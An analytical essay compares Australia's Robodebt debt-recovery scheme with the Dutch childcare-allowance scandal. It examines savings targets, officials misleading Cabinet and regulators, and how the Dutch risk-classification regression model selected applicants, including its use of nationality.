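Changing the law would not have easily solved the problem. The debts all concerned past years, so a new method of calculating them would have needed retrospective legislation, which Social Services doubted was possible. Whitecross thought the difficulty "pretty fatal". If he was right, admitting that the scheme required legislation meant risking the entire backlog and the savings that depended on it.

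Marise Payne, the minister for human services, discussed the brief with Golightly on 2 February. Payne's handwritten notes include the question of what they could do without legislating. Morrison signed the brief on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should keep working on policy and legislative changes. The brief included Social Services' advice that this measure needed new legislation, but it also said the work could go ahead under existing arrangements, though less effectively.

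Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, said that within a week Golightly told her Morrison wanted to proceed without legislation. Wilson consulted a colleague and replied that changing how income was calculated would require an amendment. Golightly did not testify at the National Anti-Corruption Commission's hearings, so Wilson's account is weaker evidence about Morrison than a document from his office would be.

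On 27 February Withnell told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. He later admitted saying so, and Paul McBride, one of the two, confirmed it. Scott Britton, who had come to the meeting with Withnell, did not remember the assurance and said it would have surprised him, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the plan. Afterwards Withnell had Ryman delete the passage describing averaging and add a statement that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income or calculated overpayments. The checklist at the end of the proposal now recorded that no legislation was necessary.

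Anyone who compared the two drafts could have seen that the proposal still covered 866,857 people, although the method had apparently changed. If the department had really given up averaging, it would have needed payslips or payroll records for a large share of them, and Withnell had already told Whitecross that the department could not afford to collect that kind of evidence.

Some officials at Social Services remained uneasy. On 4 March one of its lawyers, David Hertzberg, advised that the package clearly needed at least some legislation, and a colleague asked Britton to record this in the proposal. Britton acknowledged the message, but Human Services did not add the warning. He and Ryman may sincerely have believed that the law already allowed averaging. But when a colleague drafted a question to the department's lawyers on 22 January about whether anything prevented the use of averaged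 income, Ryman told her to hold off because "we are very safe".

### What reached Cabinet

The proposal was one of 51 that the social services portfolio sent to the Expenditure Review Committee, the group of Cabinet ministers that decides which measures enter the budget. In the weeks before a budget, the committee met for four to six hours at a time. Its members relied mostly on summaries of each measure's cost or saving and the central departments' opinions. Ministers therefore saw the savings figure quite reliably, but they received no legal warning because Human Services had not included one in the document being summarized.

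The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had seemed unenthusiastic in an early round of comments. Payne's chief of staff told her that the department had misunderstood the measure because a formatting problem had listed it as spending instead of a saving. By 24 March that department supported the measure, but the Department of Finance did not, so budget officials did not simply force this particular scheme on a reluctant agency.

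The committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015. The Cabinet papers no longer mentioned averaging, but the scheme would still use it. A month later, staff at Human Services were designing a pilot, and one of them asked a colleague in income-test policy to approve averaging for people who did not respond. She agreed, provided that people had the chance to declare their actual earnings and that averaging was a last resort.

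### From A$1.7 billion to A$4.7 billion

In May the government announced a package it expected would save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from matching employment income. Later budgets expanded the scheme, according to a summary by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, and the planned savings eventually reached A$4.7 billion. The scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

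If a government has counted on saving A$1.7 billion when planning the rest of its budget, cancelling the measure means finding that sum elsewhere or accepting a larger deficit, even if the money is not coming in. For an agency that has to offset its new spending, giving up a promised saving is much like asking for more money. Ministers and officials therefore had a reason to keep Robodebt going after the complaints of late 2016. That may not be why they did so, since they also had reputations to protect and, as the legal doubts grew, faced the prospect of having to repay people.

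By then the government had reason to distrust such forecasts. In early 2017 the Auditor-General reported on seven earlier compliance measures run between 2012 and 2016. SBS's *Audit report slams govt over Centrelink* reported that Human Services had failed to implement three of them effectively and that two more were only partly effective. Government News' *Human Services fraud and compliance blitz draws fire from Audit Office* reported that four missed their savings targets. The audit did not measure Robodebt's results, but it showed that the agency's compliance measures had often brought in less than the budget assumed. The government nevertheless kept Robodebt running until November 2019.

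### Thirty years of compliance measures

The predecessors in that audit were part of a much longer series. Jacob Priergaard's 2024 study *Not my debt* traces Robodebt's institutional origins over several decades. In that time, senior officials added compliance measures almost every year to meet annual budgets, according to *How rebuilt institutions can prevent another Robodebt*, ANU's summary of the research. The prime minister, treasurer and finance minister set the budget's priorities, and their departments negotiated with the agencies, which had to find savings and offset new spending.

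The division between the two welfare departments narrowed the choices for saving money. An agency with power over policy might propose a lower payment or a stricter eligibility rule, and ministers would have to defend the cut in public. Human Services only delivered payments, so it could save money only by working more efficiently or enforcing the existing rules more strictly. Officials came to regard data matching as the least harmful option. By 2015, according to Priergaard, they took it for granted that they would add another compliance measure and were only asking which one.

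The emails of 2014 fit this account well. At the October meeting, a discussion of possible budget measures led within hours to a request for figures on the unreviewed matches. The annual cycle may also help explain why the evidence was getting weaker, because an agency that has spent years pursuing the most obvious overpayments has to look for further savings among the doubtful ones. Priergaard's explanation works less well for the decision to raise debts on averaged income alone. Officers had worked under similar budget pressure for decades and still checked the evidence in each case, whereas fully automating the process was new. The ANU summary accepts that the institutions did not make Robodebt inevitable and do not excuse anyone who broke the law.

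### The findings on individuals

The Royal Commission put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter, which the government released in 2026. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported that every investigation the chapter recommended was complete by then. The Royal Commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The anti-corruption commission reconsidered after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. It published its conclusions in March 2026.

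| Person and position | Royal Commission's finding | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Helped to word a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging and the legal advice against it | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman |
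| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly withheld legal advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet, stopped work on a request for legal advice, and told consultants not to deliver a report | No corrupt conduct |
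| Scott Morrison, minister for social services | May have known that the proposal would mislead Cabinet, or dishonestly failed to ask | No corrupt conduct |

The National Anti-Corruption Commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Its task was narrower than the Royal Commission's. It had to decide whether particular acts in 2015, 2017 and 2018 met a statutory definition of corruption, so a finding of "no corrupt conduct" does not mean someone did their job well.

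The Royal Commission found that Morrison had understood from the February brief that the scheme would use averaging and that this would require new legislation. He then took a proposal to Cabinet that mentioned neither. The Commission also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Morrison rejected the findings against him when the main report appeared in July 2023, and said he had relied on his officials' advice that the scheme needed no legislation.

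The documents partly support each side. The drafts no longer mentioned averaging by the time the brief reached Morrison, so it is harder to be sure what he understood about the method, and the final proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. But less than five weeks before the Cabinet committee met, Morrison had signed a brief in which his own department gave the opposite advice. He could have asked why the advice had changed without any expertise in social security law.

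Other ministers' responsibility lies more in their defence of the scheme than in its design. The Royal Commission found that Stuart Robert, who was responsible for the scheme near its end, had publicly cited figures for the accuracy of the debts that he knew could not be right. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* records Shorten, the Labor minister who received the report, reading out that passage and another in which the Commission doubted that Robert had moved to end the scheme as promptly as he claimed. According to the text Shorten quoted, Renée Leon, by then the head of Human Services, had been the first to take steps to stop it.

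Several groups pursued the savings. Officials at Human Services devised the method and protected it from objections. Ministers, who wanted to be seen enforcing the rules, approved the savings, and some later defended the results in public. The central departments maintained a system that required agencies to keep finding savings, although Finance did not support this particular saving. Most officials at Social Services recognised the legal problem but accepted an assurance that it no longer existed.

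### The four questions applied to the department

Human Services meets the test for an optimizer much better than its software does. It responded to a score, as Withnell's reply to Whitecross shows. It also had alternatives, including manual reviews, a narrower use of averaging and an attempt to change the law. Officials compared the cost or yield of at least some of these, and they kept the one with the large savings estimate.

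The department was also good at getting around obstacles. When legal advice stood in the way of averaging, Withnell changed the description of the scheme and the method survived. In January 2017, the Ombudsman's office began its investigation and the department paused the scheme to fix problems with the rollout. Social Services gave the Ombudsman the unfavourable legal advice of 2014 and a new, more favourable opinion, explaining that the older advice had concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission judged that explanation false. The Ombudsman concluded in April that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. A September 2019 opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal adviser, finally stopped the scheme.

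It is much less clear whether the results of one choice changed the next. A sceptic can fairly object that Human Services was pursuing a forecast, not a result. Ryman had written that the estimated savings were "largely debt", meaning money the department expected to demand, which is not the same as money people would pay. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme criticised the projected savings as unreal and recommended that the welfare departments document the assumptions behind their estimates and show them to Finance, so that Finance could test them. An organisation that adjusted its conduct to actual receipts would be unlikely to have persisted with a scheme that cost more than twice what it saved.

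The objection is right about cash, and it changes the description of what the department was optimizing. Officials chose among plans by their predicted yield, before any money came in. A forecast can be easier to raise than a result, because officials can include more people or make more favorable assumptions without recovering a dollar. This one counted the possible overpayments of hundreds of thousands of people without deducting the false debts that averaging would produce. The feedback came through the budget process, where approval of one saving did not end the demand for more and the scheme could grow based on new forecasts. On the third question, then, the department passes for booked savings but largely fails for money collected.

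Goodhart's law explains how people with no bad intent can drift away from the purpose of their work while pursuing a good total, but it does not describe an official who knows of a legal objection and intentionally misleads the colleagues who raised it. Calling that a proxy problem would make Withnell's conduct sound accidental.

But an optimizer can be dishonest. A salesperson who lies about a delivery date to win over a reluctant customer is still pursuing the commission. Withnell's assurance to Social Services similarly helped his department by removing an objection that threatened the savings. Five weeks earlier, he had complained about losing the A$1.2 billion, so the savings were probably part of his motive. Goodhart's law helps explain why averaging looked so attractive on paper, but Withnell is still responsible for how he got it past the people who had seen what was wrong with it.

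Savings are a less convincing explanation for what Wilson did. She worked for the department that had opposed averaging, and she misled the Ombudsman two years later, when the scheme was already a public embarrassment. A wish to hide that her department had known of the legal problem would explain her conduct just as well. If so, Robodebt continued partly because of self-protection, which would have been a motive even if nobody had still cared about the savings figure.

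The Royal Commission's budget recommendations address the concealment more directly than the pressure behind it. Under these recommendations, Cabinet ministers would receive any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation along with the proposal itself, instead of relying on an official's checklist entry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government has since implemented the budget reforms. They would make the switch of 27 February 2015 much harder to repeat, but the annual demand for offsets needs a separate reform. ANU therefore argues that the recommendations alone cannot prevent another Robodebt.

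## What the Dutch risk model learned and what it decided

The Dutch risk classification model ranked applications for rent and childcare allowance so that staff could check the most doubtful ones. It never calculated what anyone owed. It learned its ranking weights from the Benefits Office's past decisions, whereas people had written every rule that Robodebt's software followed. But officials were already scoring parents on similar grounds before the Dutch model existed.

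### Points for poverty and nationality

Until 2010 the office put paying advances on time ahead of checking whether they were correct. Attitudes changed that summer, according to the parliamentary inquiry's report, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Officials began to talk of systematic fraud, and a memo of July 2010 proposed scoring risky applications on a points card. These are some of the lines that the inquiry reproduced from the memo's example:

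| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Applicant has a foreign nationality | +10 |
| Applicant is Nigerian or Dominican | +30 |
| Single parent | +5 |
| Low income | Extra points, in three tiers |
| High average monthly income | −50 |
| Has assets | −50 |
| Applicant or partner is in debt restructuring | +50 |
| Lives in a high-risk postcode | +10 |
| Over 40 with a child in day care | +20, plus 5 for each further year |

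A foreign single parent in debt restructuring, living in one of those postcodes, would have scored at least 75 before anyone looked at the childcare contract, while someone with savings and a good salary would have started at −100. The card was only an example. The inquiry did not establish that staff ever used it in this form, and there is no sign that anyone derived the points from data. But the card is good evidence of what some officials found suspicious three years before the trained model.

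The memo proposed applying the card to applications that a much simpler rule had already picked out. This rule, the high-allowance selection, was known in the office as "hot/hor", short for "high allowance/high risk", and sent every application for more than €20,000 a year to staff for a check. The tax administration had developed the method for VAT. But childcare allowance covers the largest share of the bill for parents with the lowest incomes, so in practice the rule picked out poor families who used a lot of care. The size of a claim shows how much money is at stake, which is a reason to check it, but not how likely the claim is to be wrong. Sander Koemans, a mathematician who managed the consulting firm Deloitte's work on the later model, made the same point under oath in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), the record of his public hearing.

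The office tried other single criteria too. Koemans had heard that it once checked parents whose child was officially registered at a different address, which can happen when separated parents share custody and one claims the allowance while the child is registered with the other. Staff also built an Excel model that combined several factors, including hours of care, unpaid debts to the office and the results of checks from 2009 to 2011. People who had filed correct applications before got a lower score and lighter treatment, so the office was already using old checks to decide how closely to examine new applications.

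### A model built over a long weekend

The next tool was supposed to catch mistakes before the office paid. Paul Veringmeier, who led the office's enforcement team, told the inquiry that this would protect parents as well as the state, because an application refused at the start cannot turn into a large debt later (Tweede Kamer, another *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor*, 2023). The reasoning was sound, provided the checks were fair.

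In 2012 three consulting firms presented ideas, and the office chose Deloitte. On 16 April 2013 the office's managers approved a pilot of a model that would weigh many indicators at once. Five days later the television programme *Brandpunt* reported that people from Bulgaria were fraudulently claiming Dutch allowances. The resulting uproar led officials to abandon a gradual start. On 25 April the head of the tax administration, the head of the Benefits Office and Veringmeier met and decided to speed up the work. Deloitte received its contract a day later. Over the long weekend of 27 to 30 April, the team developed the model, tested it and put it into use.

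Nobody wrote a functional design or assessed the model's effect on data protection, according to the Tweede Kamer inquiry. Experienced staff proposed the indicators. For rent allowance, these included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, how often they had moved and whether the rent was divisible by ten, presumably because people who invent a rent choose a round number. For childcare allowance, they included income, single parenthood and the age of the applicant's citizen service number. The number shows the year the state issued it, so a number issued long after the holder's birth suggests that the person immigrated.

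### How verdicts became a score

Koemans joined the project in June 2013. The model he described to the Tweede Kamer was a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. Its training cases were applications that a member of staff had already examined and marked right or wrong. The model multiplies each indicator *x* by a weight *b*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

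*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded marks most likely. If staff marked single parents' applications as wrong more often than the other indicators can explain, single parenthood gets a positive weight. A new application from a single parent will then score higher before anyone has examined it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b*₀ is −3, low income adds 1 and single parenthood adds 0.8. An applicant with neither characteristic has a *z* of −3 and a score of 0.05. A single parent on a low income has a *z* of −1.2 and a score of 0.23, and ranks higher on the list even if both applicants filled in the form perfectly.

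Koemans said that a score was meaningful only in comparison with other scores, so 0.23 does not mean a 23 per cent chance of error. One reason is that, according to a member of the committee, the training cases contained more wrong applications than right ones. A model fitted to such a mixture will tend to overestimate everyone's risk, though it may still rank people correctly.

The team had programmed several dozen indicators. Each month the software typically used 10 to 15 of them, adding one if it improved the fit. It also chose cut-off points from the data, such as the distance between home and day care beyond which errors became more common. As Koemans remembered it, the same cut-off applied to a parent in the rural north-east and a parent in Rotterdam, because each cut-off was set for the whole country.

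Each month the software scored all applications, then kept only new applications and changes that would increase an allowance. Staff received the highest-scoring cases from that list. In Koemans's time this was usually 100 to 150 cases for each of the two allowances, and sometimes 300. The number depended on how many cases staff could handle, so whether an application was treated as "high risk" depended partly on staff capacity. The number of cases later grew to about 1,000 a month, compared with 60,000 new applications and a few hundred thousand changes, as estimated by Monique van de Bospoort, who joined the office's management team in 2015. She gave these figures in her own hearing, also published as the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023).

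Staff then asked applicants for evidence and decided what, if anything, to correct. The model helped determine whose applications they reviewed, but had no part in that decision. In a 2021 letter quoted by the Tweede Kamer inquiry, the state secretary for finance acknowledged that people with the highest scores had been more likely to receive a large correction, because the office had applied the law too strictly to the cases it reviewed. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a review might cost a parent with slightly incomplete paperwork the entire allowance, which they might otherwise have kept.

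Staff also used the scores outside the monthly list. A screening team added them to its assessments of possible abuse, and other staff used them to choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. In January 2016 Deloitte warned that the scores were becoming more important across the organisation, which required a better, more up-to-date model and staff who understood what the scores meant. The ranking had been a way to divide up one month's work, but once it was attached to a person's file in another investigation, it could look like evidence against them.

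### Ninety-five per cent agreement

Before the office accepted a new version of the model, its experts reviewed the applications that version had selected and reported what share they also considered high risk. The share was usually 90 to 95 per cent, Koemans told the Tweede Kamer, and the office was pleased with this.

The percentage measured how often the experts agreed with a model whose indicators had also come from experienced staff. It did not measure the model's accuracy, because the experts gave their opinion on the day of the run, before anyone had contacted an applicant or seen a receipt. Koemans did not know whether the two groups were the same people. Even if they were not, they could easily have shared the same ideas about what a suspicious application looked like.

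Van de Bospoort was much less positive about the results. She told the Tweede Kamer that the selected cases "did not yield much more" than other kinds of cases. Her account does not directly contradict Koemans's, because she was speaking mostly of the years after 2016, when the model may have been out of date. She was also speaking from memory rather than citing a statistic. Still, she was describing what staff found when they checked the cases, which is closer to what the office needed to know than whether its experts liked the list.

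Accounts of the indicators also differ. The inquiry concluded that nobody had tested their validity or reliability beforehand, whereas Koemans testified that the software tested their statistical relevance in every run. Both may be right, because the software could test whether an indicator helped predict the mark "wrong" in the training cases, but not whether staff had given that mark fairly or whether those cases resembled the applications that nobody had checked.

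### The feedback loop

When staff finished checking a case, their verdict could become a new training case. This could create a feedback loop in which the model selects more cases from a particular group, staff find errors there, and the next version of the model gives that group higher risk scores.

This does not happen automatically. Imagine two groups of 1,000 applications, each with errors in 10 per cent of them. The model happens to select more applications from the first group, so staff check 200 of those and only 20 from the second. They find 20 errors in the first group and two in the second. Someone who counted only the errors would think the first group was ten times as risky. But a regression fitted only to the checked cases would use the error rates, which are 10 per cent in both groups. These data would, if anything, pull the model back towards treating the groups alike.

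The loop strengthens itself only if something else goes wrong. The team might count every unchecked application as correct, which would make the apparent error rates 2 per cent and 0.2 per cent, but Koemans said that it used only cases a person had examined. Staff might look harder at an application because they know the model selected it, and so find more faults in the first group than in the second. Or the 20 checks in the second group might be too few to reveal the kinds of mistake people make there, so that the model never learns to detect them. Members of the committee were describing this last problem when they said the model was always fishing in the same corner of the pond.

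Checking some applications at random is the usual remedy. Koemans testified that his team supplied lists for random samples and got some of the results back as training cases, along with cases from tips and checks on particular themes. But earlier in his testimony, a committee member had said that the committee was told at the previous hearing that there were no random samples. Koemans knew of no reports on the samples, so it is hard to tell who was right, or whether the samples were large enough to matter.

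The stronger reason to doubt a powerful feedback loop is that such a loop needs retraining. During Deloitte's main period of work, from spring 2013 to summer 2014, the team refitted the model every month, but the weights changed only a little. After the office took over, Deloitte found that the office was not retraining the model regularly and at one stage had not done so for several months. The finance ministry could give the Tweede Kamer inquiry only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019. The office may have failed to keep others, but two databases are little evidence that the model was continually learning from its own selections.

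The inquiry nevertheless listed a feedback loop of confirmation bias among the model's defects because the model repeatedly selected the same groups. Repeated selection does not prove a loop, because a formula that never changes will also pick the same kinds of people every month. If the office rarely retrained the model, that is hardly a defence of it, since any prejudice in the original training cases would have stayed in the weights without new evidence to correct it.

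Nobody is likely to settle this now. The inquiry did not receive the model, its inputs or the results of its runs, and could not establish how the training cases related to the scores. When members of parliament asked for a last attempt at a reconstruction, two state secretaries answered in DG Toeslagen's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (2025) that they strongly doubted it would produce anything new. They also could not explain why the office had chosen indicators related to nationality or origin.

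### Who was selected

The best-known figures on the people selected come from a table the office gave an advisory committee in December 2019. The table compares a group labelled "highest run" with everyone else.

| Characteristic | "Highest run" | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Lives in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
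| Has Dutch nationality | 78.8% | 95.5% |

According to the caption in the Tweede Kamer inquiry's report, these figures come from the high-allowance selection rather than the model. If that is correct, the income gap follows largely from the €20,000 rule, since the biggest allowances go to people with low incomes and many hours of care. But the model may also have contributed to the figures. Deloitte also used the word "run" for a monthly round of the model, and the state secretary's 2021 letter described much the same groups as overrepresented in the model's selections. It is therefore safest to treat the percentages as evidence about the office's selection methods together, not about the trained model alone.

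They also don't show how often each group made mistakes. The state secretary thought that demographics partly explained the pattern but could not rule out bias. Separating the two would require comparing people who received similar allowances and then looking at error rates from random checks, which the surviving records do not allow.

In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the model had used the nationality of childcare applicants as an indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. This was unlawful, and the authority called it discriminatory. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, told the inquiry that the distinction had no objective justification, because a resident with a valid permit can receive the allowance without being Dutch. In 2021 the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and for two other violations by the office, which had kept records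 of Dutch citizens' second nationalities and used nationality in investigations of organised fraud.

The model treated nationality as statistically relevant if it helped to predict which applications staff had marked as wrong. If staff had looked harder at foreigners' applications, as the 2010 card would have had them do, nationality could have passed that test for that reason alone. This weakens a defence that Koemans's evidence suggests the office might have offered, that the software kept nationality only when it was statistically relevant. Even a real difference between groups would not have given the office a right to treat a person as riskier for being foreign.

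### Whether the model was optimizing

Fitting the model was optimization in a sense that nothing in the Robodebt code was. The procedure scored different sets of weights by how well they reproduced the marks in the training cases and kept the best set. When the team added new cases and refitted the model, the results of earlier checks could change the weights.

Within narrow limits, the fitting procedure could even reach a good score another way. If someone removes nationality from the list of indicators, a new fit can shift some of its weight to the age of the citizen service number, which carries part of the same information. But the procedure could choose only among indicators that people had programmed. It could not obtain more data or lengthen the list of people to check, and between fits the model was a fixed formula. On the test's four questions, the model therefore belongs somewhere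 between the thermostat and the salesperson, and the fitting procedure should score higher than the formula it produced.

The fitting procedure optimized a proxy because it used officials' past verdicts to represent whether applicants were entitled to the money they had requested. Robodebt's averaged income was also a poor proxy for actual income, but its designers programmed the division directly and did not fit the formula to data.

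Each case used to train the Dutch model was labelled 0 or 1 whatever the amount involved, so the proxy was not money. A €40 mistake counted as much as a €15,000 one. To maximise recoveries, the office could have trained the model to predict the size of the correction instead. People did take money into account in their choices around the model. For instance, they excluded changes that would reduce an allowance, however high the score. According to the inquiry, the original purpose was to find errors because they led to large repayments. But these choices did not make the model rank parents by how much money could be recovered from them.

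No one had trained the model to find fraud, either. Koemans told the Tweede Kamer that the available data could not distinguish fraud from an honest mistake, and he was sure that the people working with the model knew this. The office used it against fraud anyway. Veringmeier told the Tweede Kamer that when he arrived in 2011, parents were making huge numbers of errors because they could not cope with the rules, and that the office immediately saw these errors as abuse. Official guidelines later required the office to report every correction above €10,000 for possible prosecution, whatever the cause. Most of those corrections were not the result of fraud, he said, and the office took most of the cases back, usually without imposing a fine. By then, parents who had made expensive mistakes had already been counted as suspected fraudsters.

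## Who pursued the recovery target in the Netherlands

Counting mistakes as fraud also made it seem that the government could save a lot of money by fighting fraud. In 2010, three years before the Benefits Office began using its model, a new Dutch government booked savings of €180 million a year from tougher action against welfare fraud. The figure was based on counts of people who had broken a rule, whether or not they had meant to.

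### The €180 million

Before an election, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB) calculates what the parties' plans would cost or save. In 2010 it estimated that the benefit fraud measures proposed by the PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party, would bring in €180 million. The Tweede Kamer inquiry found an email in which an official at the Ministry of Social Affairs told an adviser to Mark Rutte that the bureau had given the PVV this figure "under some pressure". The official did not work for the bureau, so the remark is second-hand.

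That autumn Rutte's VVD and the Christian Democrats (CDA) formed a government with the PVV's support in parliament. Their agreement included the same €180 million as a savings target, along with a plan to stop people's benefits for three months if they committed fraud. The bureau's calculation for the agreement was short:

(29,180 + 27,000) × €3,200 = €179.8 million

There were 29,180 recorded cases of social-assistance fraud in 2008. The insurance schemes for unemployment, disability and sickness had 27,000 recorded violations, and an average benefit over three months was €3,200.

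The inquiry calls the estimate wrong mainly because neither count measured deliberate fraud. A violation of the insurance rules can be an honest mistake. The social-assistance figure came from Statistics Netherlands, which counted people as fraudulent if they had failed to report something correctly, completely or on time and could have received too much as a result. Its register held suspected cases, and the agency warned that nobody could infer the total amount of fraud from them. It had stopped publishing a total in November 2009 because its method did not give an accurate picture.

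The formula also assumed that a harsher penalty would deter nobody. Each person who stopped breaking the rules would have reduced the penalty's yield by €3,200, although the state would also have stopped overpaying them.

The Ministry of Social Affairs had to deliver the savings but had not helped set the target. Its officials wrote on 1 October 2010 that the sum would be hard to reach even with draconian penalties. Unemployment benefit is funded by insurance premiums, so recovering it would not reduce the ministry's budget. For this reason, Rob Krug, who ran enforcement policy at the ministry, thought that at least half of the €180 million could not count towards the target.

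Krug gave the minister, Henk Kamp, better-supported figures that pointed to a much lower yield, but Kamp kept the target. He testified that a minister could not reopen a sum in the coalition agreement, and that pressure from the target helped produce a good law quickly. In January 2012 the Council of State objected that stopping benefits for three months would breach the state's duty of care, and the cabinet eventually dropped that penalty. The target remained, even though the bureau had calculated it from the penalty. The new law started six months late, and one of the ministry's project leaders recalled that the ministry had to find about €50 million elsewhere in its budget to make up for the lost savings.

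Robodebt's officials started with a backlog of cases and then estimated what it was worth. In the Netherlands, the sum was set first, and officials then had to find measures and people to fit it.

### From €10 million to €25 million

Childcare allowance had worried the budget ministries for years. In 2007 the state planned to spend €1.6 billion on it and overspent by €0.5 billion. The Finance Ministry insisted that the Education Ministry, which was then responsible for the allowance, cover the overrun itself. Christianne Mattijssen, Education's director for childcare, testified that the money might otherwise have had to come from schools, universities or research. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, the ministries' talks became an argument over whose budget would cover the shortfall, and nobody discussed what the choices would mean for parents.

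The 2010 agreement did not say how much of the €180 million should come from childcare allowance. In the spring of 2011, the tax administration estimated that tackling fraud there could bring in €10 million a year, but childcare needed to contribute €25 million to reach the total. According to a Finance Ministry document from that August, Social Affairs raised the estimate to €25 million a year under "(political) pressure" from Finance and from General Affairs, the prime minister's ministry. The document's author assumed that Social Affairs had agreed the increase with the tax administration, or at least told it.

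The tax administration's estimate may have been poor, but it was an attempt to work out how much enforcement could yield. The €25 million was instead the amount the coalition needed to reach its total, and nobody had found another €15 million of fraud.

### The 2013 business case

The Benefits Office was short of staff. It had about 900 full-time employees for six million households, and the cabinet had been cutting the tax administration's budget since 2010. After the television report about Bulgarian fraudsters, State Secretary Frans Weekers announced in May 2013 that the office would hold back advance payments on applications that looked risky. That meant more checks and more staff.

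The Finance Ministry was looking for money at the same time, and in June its budget inspectors asked for extra revenue from fighting fraud. The minutes of a fraud management meeting on 22 July record that the cabinet still needed money, and a member of the team invited colleagues to propose business cases. The office could have its staff if it showed they would pay for themselves.

The Belastingdienst's *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen* (2013), completed a month later, put the cost at €33 million a year. Of this, €25 million was for the tax administration's own staff and computers, and €8 million was for the Interior Ministry, mainly to improve the population register and pay for checks by municipalities. Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare allowance, and the Interior Ministry, on behalf of rent allowance, each contributed €16.5 million. Both expected to get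 the money back by paying out less in allowances.

The two ministries also had a guarantee that the tax administration would compensate them if the savings fell below €33 million a year, according to Leijten and Van Huffelen (2020), in *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP) aan de Minister-President*, a record of an MP's written questions and the state secretary's answers. The guarantee made any shortfall a debt for the tax administration, which an ordinary budget estimate would not have done.

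The business case also contained a much bigger number. It forecast that the measures would cut spending by €245.6 million in 2014, €234.6 million in 2015 and €122.8 million a year after that. These sums are easy to confuse:

| Sum per year | What it was |
|---|---|
| €180 million | The 2010 savings target for fraud across social security |
| €25 million (2011) | The part of that target assigned to childcare allowance |
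| €122.8 million | The long-run savings forecast for the 2013 measures |
| €33 million | The cost of the 2013 measures, which the two ministries had to get back |
| €25 million (2013) | The tax administration's part of that cost, and the yield that the office's managers remembered having to show |

The two €25 million sums may match by coincidence. The 2011 sum concerned childcare alone, while the 2013 sum had to be earned back partly through rent allowance.

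The forecast is also consistent with the target, because the guarantee covered only what the ministries had put in. The tax administration expected the remaining €90 million or so as profit but did not have to deliver it.

### How the forecast reached €122.8 million

The Belastingdienst document states its assumptions, so most of the forecast can be reconstructed. The office expected to withhold 251,000 advances a year. It attributed 120,000 of these to risk profiles, just the midpoint of a range from 40,000 to 200,000. It assumed that 40 per cent of the affected applicants would not be entitled to the money. For childcare allowance, 40 per cent of about 78,000 withheld advances, at an average of €4,000 each, comes to roughly €124 million. Rent and healthcare allowances brought the forecast total for 2014 to €245.6 million.

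The long-run figure is half of this because, without the new checks, the office would still have found the errors, but only after paying the money out. It would then have had to demand the money back. The figure is based on the assumption that the office would never collect half of those debts, so only that half counted as a lasting saving.

According to a footnote, the office failed to collect about 10 per cent of the money it reclaimed in 2013. The authors assumed 50 per cent because they expected many of the withheld advances to involve fraud, and fraudsters are less likely to pay. At 10 per cent, the lasting saving would have been about a fifth of the forecast, less than the measures cost. The business case therefore made financial sense only if the new checks caught people who would not have paid the money back.

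### What the review teams found

The money paid for four new review teams, two in 2013 and two more by 2016. Their Dutch name translates roughly as "intensive subject-focused supervision". Staff were supposed to find patterns of fraud by examining a person across several years and allowances, rather than a single application. Most of their cases came from the risk classification model's monthly list.

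The teams found hardly any fraud. Van de Bospoort, who became responsible for enforcement in 2016, told the Tweede Kamer that they passed few if any cases to the tax investigators. She based this partly on an internal evaluation she had commissioned in 2017. The broad reviews were also slow, because parents needed time to find several years of documents. Managers pressed for more output, and the teams gradually became more of "a regular team", as she put it, checking only whether the current application met the rules.

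The fraud investigators found little fraud, but their teams still had to earn back their cost. The Tweede Kamer inquiry concluded that this financial incentive led them to look for incorrect applications instead. Van de Bospoort described the change more favourably, as a way to catch errors early. It also suited the business case, because the yield did not depend on whether a refused applicant had been dishonest.

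The yield also did not depend much on whether the applicant was entitled to the money. The 2013 plan was to record how many applications the new measures stopped and how much money those applications involved. Applicants had to prove their case, sometimes by bringing documents to a counter. The plan's motto, written in English, was "No show, no money". Someone who was entitled to the allowance but couldn't produce the right papers added as much to the yield as someone who had claimed for a child who didn't exist. The inquiry called the burden of proof excessive.

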